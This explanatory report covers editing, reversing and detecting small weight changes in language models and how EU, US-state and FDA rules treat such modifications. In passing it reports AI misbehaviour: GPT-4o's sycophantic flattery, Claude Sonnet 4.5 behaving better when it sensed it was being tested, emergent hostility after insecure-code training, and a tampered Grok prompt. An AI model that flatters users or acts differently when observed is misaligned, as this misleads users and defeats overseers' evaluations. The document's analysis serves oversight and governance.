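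*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes SoLA, which avoids shared entries by giving each edit its own small adapter. SoLA freezes the adapter and its keys after training, so later edits can't alter them. Deleting an edit's keys switches off only that edit. In a small T5 model, SoLA scored 0.99 on the edited questions and 0.73 on the model's original test, about the same as the unedited model's 0.72. (These scores swap the published table's two column labels, because its figures for GRACE match those of Hartvigsen and colleagues only when the labels are swapped.) The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the matching works in a current chat assistant.

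### Subtracting an edit

A developer who has stored the update $\Delta$ can recover the original weights by computing $(W+\Delta)-\Delta = W$. This is exact in theory, but computers store each weight with limited precision. The common bfloat16 format can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. If an edit adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1 and the weight doesn't change. Subtracting 0.003 afterwards gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961 because the format is finer just below 1, so the undo changes a weight that the edit didn't. Errors of this size rarely matter, but keeping the old matrix, which takes 117 MB of storage, avoids them.

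Later edits are a bigger problem. According to *Baseline*, a 2025 paper on versioning data, people expect a selective undo to produce the result they would have had if that one operation had never occurred but all the later ones had. Deleting the operation from the history doesn't give that result when later operations depended on its effects.

Weight edits do depend on each other in this way, because ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all compute their updates from the current weights. Let the first edit turn $W_0$ into $W_1 = W_0 + \Delta_1$. A second ROME edit, with key $k_2$ and target $v_2$, adds

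$$\Delta_2 = (v_2 - W_1k_2)\,c_2^{\top}, \qquad c_2^{\top}k_2 = 1.$$

If the developer now subtracts $\Delta_1$, the second key produces

$$(W_0 + \Delta_2)k_2 = W_0k_2 + v_2 - W_1k_2 = v_2 - \Delta_1k_2.$$

The second edit misses its target by exactly the amount that the first edit had leaked onto its key.

The two-dimensional example from earlier makes this concrete. The edit for the Tern 2, with key $(1,0)$, also moved the cheaper pump's output from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0.8, 1.4)$. Suppose the company notices and makes a second edit that returns the cheaper pump to $(0.8, 0.6)$. With the identity matrix as the covariance, the two updates are

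$$\Delta_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-0.64&-0.48\end{pmatrix}.$$

Months later the company subtracts $\Delta_1$, but neither pump's output returns to its original value. The cheaper pump's output becomes $(0.8, -0.2)$, because the second edit still cancels a leak that is no longer there. The Tern 2's output becomes $(1, -0.64)$ instead of the original $(1, 0)$.

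Before subtracting $\Delta_1$, the company can compute $\Delta_1k_2$ for every later edit. Where the result is near zero, subtraction is safe in that layer. Otherwise, the company should go back to $W_0$ and recompute the edits it still wants, in order. This requires the original matrix and the edit requests, while the stored updates are of little use. The company also needs to recompute the target $v_2$, because gradient descent found it by running a model that contained the first edit.

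### When the record is lost

A developer may inherit an edited model without any log of the edits. If the original weights still exist, putting them back is simple, but the developer may first want to know what the edits were. The difference between the two versions reveals a lot. For a ROME edit, multiplying the update by the covariance matrix gives

$$\Delta W\,C = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*},$$

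so every row is a multiple of the edited subject's key. For a batch of MEMIT edits, the rank of the update gives the number of facts, and the rows span the space of their keys. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, ranked candidate subjects by how much of each one's key lay in that space. In Llama3-8B-Instruct they recovered over 99% of the edited subjects, from a candidate list that contained the right ones.

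If a company edits someone's phone number out of a model and publishes both versions, an attacker can compare them to learn whose number was removed. A stored update contains the same difference, so the file is sensitive when the edit concerned personal data.

If the original weights are gone, the developer can try to remove the edit from the edited matrix. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reasoned that an edit has to be unusually strong to override the old answer, so it should appear in the matrix's largest singular components. They removed the top few components, left the rest unchanged, and tested this method on 310 single ROME edits.

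| Model | Next word matches the original model | Still gives the edited answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 80% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 26% |

The method needs no information about the edit. Llama-3-8B scored about the same on six general tasks before and after the removal. But the method was much less effective on the newer models. In one published example, the Qwen model still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series after the removal.

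Removing a matrix's top components also gives a rough test for whether anyone has edited it, because the removal changed continuations of random Wikipedia text more often in edited models. Across 16 versions with different numbers of components removed, edited copies of Llama-3-8B gave 1.84 different continuations on average, and the unedited model gave 1.36. With a gap this small, the test could easily misclassify an individual model.

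Stripping the top components removes every edit in the matrix, including the ones worth keeping. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, propose a method that aims to remove only the unwanted edits, assuming a detector has already identified them. The method gives each entry of the top singular vectors a gate between 0 and 1, and trains the gates so that the model answers prompts about the unwanted facts as the stripped model would. They compared this with using AlphaEdit to edit those facts back towards the stripped model's answers.

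The main test involved making 100 edits and then trying to undo 50 of them. Each cell below shows two figures for LLaMA3-8B. The first is how often the next word matched the original model's on the 50 edits meant to be undone, and the second is how often it matched the edited model's on the 50 edits meant to be kept.

| Method | ROME, CounterFact | ROME, ZsRE | MEMIT, CounterFact | MEMIT, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
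| No removal | 28%, 100% | 3%, 100% | 21%, 100% | 3%, 100% |
| Strip top components | 79%, 31% | 79%, 4% | 61%, 24% | 57%, 4% |
| Edit back | 76%, 91% | 61%, 86% | 59%, 77% | 38%, 47% |
| Gates | 76%, 84% | 73%, 87% | 59%, 55% | 47%, 49% |

The gates did better than editing back on ZsRE but worse on CounterFact, so the simpler method is a reasonable first attempt. With MEMIT on ZsRE, both methods damaged about half of the edits they were supposed to keep. MEMIT spreads each fact over several layers, which may make the edits harder to separate.

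All these methods can work only if the old answer is still somewhere in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, give good evidence that it usually is. They used 3,000 edits to train a single mask that sets a fixed part of an edited matrix to zero, then tested it on edits that weren't in the training set. Across three models, zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of the matrix made the old answer more likely than the new one for 68% to 82% of these edits. The mask was trained on other facts and can't contain the old answers, so they must have survived in the model.

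Their explanation is that ROME and MEMIT write an abnormally strong signal, and later layers attend to it so strongly that the old fact doesn't reach the output. When they applied the mask before editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports something similar for repeated training. After twenty rounds of new facts, the model answered some earlier questions wrongly, but the original facts were still detectable in its probabilities.

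The mask has the side effect of raising perplexity, from 10.8 to 12.5 in LLaMA-3.2 with MEMIT edits. The original model's perplexity was 9.5. A company that kept its old matrix has no reason to use any of these repairs.

### Does an edit survive further training?

The heating company might correct the Tern 2's warranty with a weight edit in March, then fine-tune the model in April to stop it from using the phrase "rest assured". Even if the April training samples never mention the Tern 2, training on them could undo the March edit. Two studies that first appeared in 2025 tested whether edits survive this kind of unrelated training.

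Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used several methods to edit 50 facts that a model predicted with high confidence. They then fine-tuned the edited models on data from which they had removed any text that shared keywords with the facts. For comparison, they tracked 100 unedited facts. These are the results for Llama3-8B after fine-tuning on general instructions.

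| Editing method | Layers edited, of 32 | Edited facts kept | Unedited facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6 | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 1 | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 27 to 32 | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Edits made with MALMEN, the successor to MEND, lasted as well as the model's own knowledge. MALMEN edited the last six layers, while the other two methods edited early ones, which may explain some of its advantage.

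High confidence right after an edit didn't predict that the edit would last. In one GPT-2 XL example, ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and the edited model gave "Apple" a probability of 99%. After less than one pass through the fine-tuning data, this fell to 13%, and Intel became the most likely answer. In general, the models moved to a related wrong answer and seldom returned to the original one. Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME had erased the old fact, but the mask experiments suggest that it hadn't, at least for most edits. It seems more likely that fine-tuning weakened the edit without removing whatever was blocking the old answer.

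*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 254 combinations of model, edit and training method. The table shows the success rate of 100 ZsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
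| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 97% | 68% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93% | 58% | 22% |

Full fine-tuning left almost every edit in GPT-J intact but destroyed most edits in Llama 2. In GPT2-XL, the outcome depended on the editing method. A developer couldn't have predicted the result for any one of these models from the other two.

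Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they occupy directions that ordinary text doesn't use, so later training can overwrite them without penalty. This is doubtful for the edited matrix because, as in last-layer training, a gradient step doesn't change the matrix's output for keys that don't overlap with the training keys. Either the training text does use those directions, or the damage comes from other layers.

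One precaution is to freeze the edited layers during later training, but the two studies disagree about whether this works. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48, edits near the bottom of the model lasted as well as its original knowledge. Training five layers around the edited one was the most destructive choice.

Cheng and colleagues report the opposite in Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits. Success was 98% after training all layers, 72% with the edited layers frozen, and 66% after training only the edited layers. With 1,000 edits, the figures were 90.55%, 60.3%, and 57.8%.

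The figures for training all layers look like a mistake. In the study's main results, fine-tuning Llama 2 after the same kinds of edits left between 48% and 66% of 100 edits working, depending on the training method. Those results give the figures of 98% and 90.55% for GPT2-XL trained with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The figures for Llama 2 with DoRA are 61% and 56.9%. Compared with these, freezing the edited layers helped a little, which would agree with Wen and Zhang. The comparison is tentative because the frozen-layer runs may have used different settings.

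Freezing the edited matrix doesn't guarantee that the edit survives, because the edit also depends on the layers below producing the same key and the layers above using the value in the same way. Suppose later training changes the Tern 2's key from $(1,0)$ to $(0.8,0.6)$. The edited matrix in the earlier example would then add 0.8 along the second axis instead of 1, which could be enough for the model to answer "two" again. Training only the layers above the edit keeps the key the same, but it could still change how those layers use the value.

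Further training is an equally unreliable way to remove an edit. Many edits survive it, and when one doesn't, the model may give a third answer instead of returning to the original. Cheng and colleagues describe an edit that changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. In some cases, fine-tuning even made a previously failed edit work, probably by weakening another edit that had interfered with it.

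So the heating company shouldn't count on a later training run to keep or remove the warranty correction. It would do better to fine-tune the unedited model first, then compute the warranty edit on the result and test both repairs again. When the new model arrives in seven months, the company should check whether its developers started from the original weights or the edited ones. If they started from the edited ones, some or all of the old edit may remain.

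### Three temporary changes in practice

Developers rarely publish enough about a temporary change for outsiders to follow it from start to finish, but their own accounts document three cases fairly well.

Golden Gate Claude was a public demonstration that Anthropic ran for 24 hours in May 2024. Its researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge came up, and the demonstration amplified that feature. Asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In Anthropic's published research, amplifying the feature more strongly made the model describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic had not changed any weights, so it had none to restore when it took the demonstration offline. The change was temporary but not narrow, since the bridge turned up in answers on every subject.

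**GPT-4o's sycophancy.** OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed poor decisions. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a lasting fix by restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The rollback also removed whatever else the update had improved.

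OpenAI published two accounts within a week. It attributed the behaviour to several training changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had passed OpenAI's offline tests and a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A saved checkpoint made the recovery possible, and people decided to use it after reading complaints.

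**Steering against test awareness.** Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, which raised the possibility that it behaved well only for that reason. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the activations that seemed to represent test awareness, suppressed them while the model ran, and repeated some of the safety tests. The steering ended with each test and was never part of the released model.

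With steering applied, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, though Anthropic still judged it better behaved overall than its earlier models. The increase suggests that the model's awareness of being tested had improved its original scores, but some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect of the steering.

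## Who may make such a change, and under what conditions?

In all three of those cases, the company that ran the model decided alone when to make the change and when to end it. The law mostly leaves such decisions to developers. The rules that do cover changes to a model apply only when the change took enough computing power or altered the model's behaviour or capabilities enough, depending on the rule.

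### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025, explain what happens to these duties when someone changes the model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different dates in 2026 for what appear to be the same guidelines, probably by mistake.

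If the original provider makes the change, the Commission treats the result as the same model. The provider must keep that model's documentation up to date throughout its lifecycle, which starts with the first large training run. So even a rank-one edit by the provider falls under the Act, although it may require only one more entry in the technical file.

When another company makes the change, that company becomes a provider only if it causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If training the original model took $C_0$ and the modification took $C_m$, the threshold is

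$$C_m > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_0.$$

A company that can't find out or estimate $C_0$ uses a fixed figure instead. The figure is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP otherwise.

Suppose the heating company's assistant runs on LLaMA3-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so $C_0$ is about $7\times10^{23}$ and the threshold is about $2.4\times10^{23}$. A ROME edit that takes 20 gradient steps on 20 prompts of 20 tokens each processes 8,000 tokens and needs about $4\times10^{14}$ operations, or about one 600-millionth of the threshold. Computing the covariance matrix takes more operations than the edit itself, but still a tiny fraction of the threshold.

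The heating company therefore doesn't become a provider. If it did, its duties would cover only the changes it made and the new data it used. A customer who fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface is harder to classify. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

The one-third figure is only an indicator. The guidelines aren't binding, the Commission promises to assess cases individually, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Suppose a company used a rank-one edit to stop a very capable model from refusing dangerous requests. The edit would use almost no computing power but could well cause a significant change in systemic risk. The company could be considered a provider under the guidelines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that conclusion much harder to support, because it presents the threshold as the specific circumstance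 in which a modifier becomes a provider.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act uses a different trigger for high-risk uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. According to Mayer Brown, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and a system already in service by then comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Mayer Brown mentions no compute figure for this. An employer with such a system might edit its model in 2028 to stop it marking down applicants with career gaps. Even a tiny edit could change who gets an interview, so the employer would have to judge whether it was a significant design change.

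The guidelines cover only the AI Act, and the Commission notes that they don't apply to liability law. They therefore don't determine who pays when an assistant gives a customer the wrong warranty information.

### The Code of Practice on updating risk assessments

Providers of the most capable models have further duties in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and its provider must then assess and reduce that risk for as long as the model is in use. Providers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

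Signatories of the Code run a full risk assessment before they release a model. They then monitor it and run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that they choose and justify in a written framework. The Code suggests basing these points on measures such as time, training compute, stage of development and user access. It doesn't suggest edits to the weights as a trigger, but a developer could add them. The EU's AI Office gets the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation, so officials can see whether any of a developer's triggers would apply to a small edit.

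The Code also requires signatories to reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that it no longer works, such as when a model has developed "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities" (tendencies to behave in certain ways) that alter its systemic risk. An edit that made a model deceptive would probably count as such a change, however few weights it touched, but one that corrected a warranty would not.

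Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model before release. They update the report as the risks change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has proposed a non-binding template, *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which has a section on such updates.

### Three American states and the word "substantially"

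California, New York and Illinois regulate "frontier" developers. New York and California both set the threshold for a frontier model at more than $10^{26}$ training operations, over a hundred times as many as LLaMA3-8B took. The laws address catastrophes, which under California's SB 53 include events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

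These laws use computing power to determine which developers they cover, but not which changes. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The developer doesn't need anyone's permission to deploy, and in the first instance it also decides whether a modification is substantial.

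New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its amended text on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act has the same trigger for a transparency report, but it also requires large developers to explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Outsiders can then check a developer's conduct against its own published test. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*), and those rules could define how much change is enough.

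Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are outside the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These exclusions don't mention editing the weights of someone else's model. But a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model, and computing one rank-one update hardly counts as training one.

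Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and has the same trigger. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law doesn't define "substantial". Large developers must review their safety frameworks every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. From 2028 they must also pay for annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could ask why a developer had classed a particular edit as insubstantial.

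One part of these laws applies to unauthorized edits of any size. In Illinois, the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's version mentions both insiders and outsiders. These protections are meant to stop an employee from secretly changing even one matrix in an unreleased frontier model, but the same edit made with permission would probably trigger no requirements.

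The California Legislature expected *California SB 53* (2025) to leave some risks uncovered. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Approving kinds of change in advance

US regulators of medical devices have a more developed answer. A manufacturer whose device contains AI must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change to the software. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain kinds of change when it first reviews the device, and the manufacturer can make them later without applying again. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It covers all three of the FDA's main routes to market, along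 with labelling and quality control (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. A plan is needed only for changes that would otherwise require a new submission, and any change outside the plan still goes to the FDA.

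In a hypothetical case, the maker of a device that classifies photographs of skin lesions suspects that the classifier may rely on objects in the picture that are unrelated to the disease.

- The description allows the maker to change the final layer's weights to reduce reliance on such an object. It doesn't allow new types of lesion or new groups of patients.
- The protocol requires fresh test images and sets two pass marks. The difference in accuracy between images with and without the object must end at 5 points or less, and accuracy on images without it may fall by at most 2 points. If a change fails either mark, the maker keeps the old weights.
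- The impact assessment covers what happens if the change makes the device miss a cancer, and how several such changes might interact.

A year later the maker finds that the classifier relies on coloured patches. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues had the same problem with a research classifier, and this example uses their figures. The difference in accuracy was 26 points. Retraining the last convolutional layer reduced it to 11.5 points but lowered accuracy on clean images from 61.5% to 53.0%, which fails both marks. Editing the final layer instead reduced the difference to 4.5 points and left accuracy on clean images at 60.0%, which passes both. The maker could release the edit and record the results without a new submission, although a real device would need much better accuracy to begin with. If the maker then wanted the device to recognise a rare cancer it had never been trained on, it would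 have to make a new submission to the FDA.

The regulator decides once which kinds of change are acceptable and how to test them, and the manufacturer then applies the tests, regardless of how much computing a change takes. Small edits are not exempt, but they avoid a long wait for approval. This works only if someone has foreseen the kind of fault. A plan limited to objects in photographs would not help if the device started giving worse results on pictures from a new model of phone.

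### Compute triggers and behaviour triggers

A modifier who fine-tunes all of a model's weights crosses the EU threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, because the number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion.

GPT-4o became hostile on unrelated subjects after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each had 500 tokens, that was 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold for such a model. Setting one weight of Mistral-7B to zero took no training and reduced its score on a science test to chance. The threshold can also capture changes that have little effect. A company that trained a model on another 5 trillion tokens of ordinary web text would cross it even if the model still answered customers much as before.

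The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily before they start. Setting the threshold relative to the original model treats large and small models alike. A fixed list of capabilities would be hard to write for models with so many uses. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the threshold today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. A high threshold also lets small firms make minor changes, such as correcting a model's warranty information, without hiring a lawyer.

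The argument for a trigger based on behaviour is that a model's behaviour is what harms people, regardless of the resources used to change it. But a developer can find out how behaviour has changed only by testing the model after the change. The results depend heavily on the test, as *The Mirage of Model Editing* showed for reliability scores. Developers can also misjudge a change in advance, as OpenAI did when it expected the sycophantic GPT-4o update to be subtle.

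A behaviour trigger also gives developers a reason to test less, because they have to report only the changes in behaviour that they find. The word "substantially" creates this problem in the three state laws unless someone specifies a minimum set of tests. The FDA's plans avoid it because the agency sees the protocol before the manufacturer makes any change.

Each trigger seems to suit a different purpose. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which companies must document their training data and methods, since companies that use a lot of it usually have a lot to document. It is nearly useless for deciding whether a particular edit needs further review before it reaches users. The Code's two steps make more sense for that purpose, with quick tests at set points and a full assessment if they find something material. The quick tests would have to run on every change, because neither the number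 of weights changed nor the GPU time used predicts which edits will have effects beyond their target. Open weights let anyone make such edits, including harmful ones, and no trigger in these rules will cover all of them.

A simpler option within a company is to require a review whenever anyone changes a live system, without first measuring compute or behaviour. This would be far too burdensome as a law for every developer, but software companies already review code changes this way, and xAI had such a rule when its chatbot went wrong.

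### The conditions developers set for themselves

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company found that someone had changed the system prompt without authorization, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change involved no training and did not alter the model's weights. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

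xAI already reviewed changes to prompts, but the person who made this one had got round the review. It was also the second such incident. In February, xAI had blamed an unauthorized change when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. After the May incident, the company announced three controls, which IT-Online quotes from its statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and invite comments on every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

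These controls are company policy, and announcing them doesn't show that they work. The second, mandatory review, matters most, because a review that an employee can skip protects only against honest mistakes. The first, publishing the prompt, would be much less useful for a weight edit. Anyone can read a prompt and see that it mentions South Africa, but a rank-one update is a long list of numbers. To be as open about an edit, a developer would have to publish a description of it and its test results. Publishing the numbers might reveal private information, since Sun and colleagues could recover the edited subjects from them.

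OpenAI's conditions address more serious dangers than a stray phrase. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. The requirements depend on whether a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after its model Astra came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity.

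A month later OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system is acceptably safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

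OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's current process, which includes safety cases. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. Research models run in closed environments, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

As OpenAI describes them, these reviews take place when a model moves from one stage to the next. A small edit to a model that is already public doesn't move it to a new stage. OpenAI may well review such edits under another procedure, but the published account contains no rule for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for SB 53 and the EU Code, is likewise organised around whole models and catastrophic or systemic risks.

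### When the customer fears the vendor's edits

Customers can also worry about changes that the vendor is authorized to make. This worry has become part of a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

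The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court accepted that argument by two votes to one and upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk. Anthropic says the government is punishing it for its speech. In August, a federal court in California had agreed with the company about a parallel designation under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

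The ruling concerns one company and one designation, and it sets no general rule about editing models. Still, a vendor that can correct a model in a day can also change it in ways the customer doesn't want. A customer who holds a copy of the weights can detect any change by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file. A customer who uses the model over the internet has to rely on a contract and repeated tests, and the tests may miss a narrow edit.

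### Conditions for a small, temporary edit

No rule described here requires the heating company to get approval for its two repairs, but it can borrow conditions from companies and regulators that deal with greater risks. The last column gives each condition's status at the company or regulator it comes from. For the heating company, all seven would be company policy.

| Condition | For the Tern 2 warranty edit | Closest existing rule | Status of that rule |
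|---|---|---|---|
| Named approver | The head of customer support, who did not compute the edit | OpenAI's leaders accept or reject safety recommendations | Company policy |
| Stated scope | The warranty term of the Tern 2, and no other answer | Description of modifications in an FDA plan | Device regulation |
| Expiry date | The day the new model goes live, and no later than seven months from now | None; the EU Code has a yearly review of the whole framework | Proposal |
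| Tests | Pass marks set before the edit, and a full run on the final system | Protocol in an FDA plan; lighter tests under the EU Code | Device regulation; voluntary code |
| Log | The request, the update, the test results, and who approved it | Technical documentation that EU providers keep up to date | Law, for model providers |
| Rollback | The old matrix, stored and tried out once before release | None for small edits; xAI reversed its prompt change | Proposal |
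| Notice to users | A line in the release notes, and a correction to customers who were told two years | Transparency reports in California, New York and Illinois | Law, for frontier developers |

xAI's rule failed because an employee could bypass it, so the serving software should load a new matrix or steering vector only after the approver signs off. This should also apply when an AI agent computes the edit.

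The company could also follow the FDA's approach and approve two kinds of change in advance: corrections to a single product fact and the removal of a stock phrase. An engineer could then release either within a day if it passed the agreed tests. Any other change, such as one to how the assistant handles complaints, would need a new decision.

The expiry date has the least support in existing rules, and a small company is the most likely to forget it. A calendar entry is easy to ignore, so it is safer for the serving software to warn the approver a month ahead and stop loading the edit on the expiry date unless someone renews it. But if the new model is late, switching the edit off would bring back the two-year answer, so the approver has to check before the date whether the assistant still needs the correction and whether five years is still the right term.
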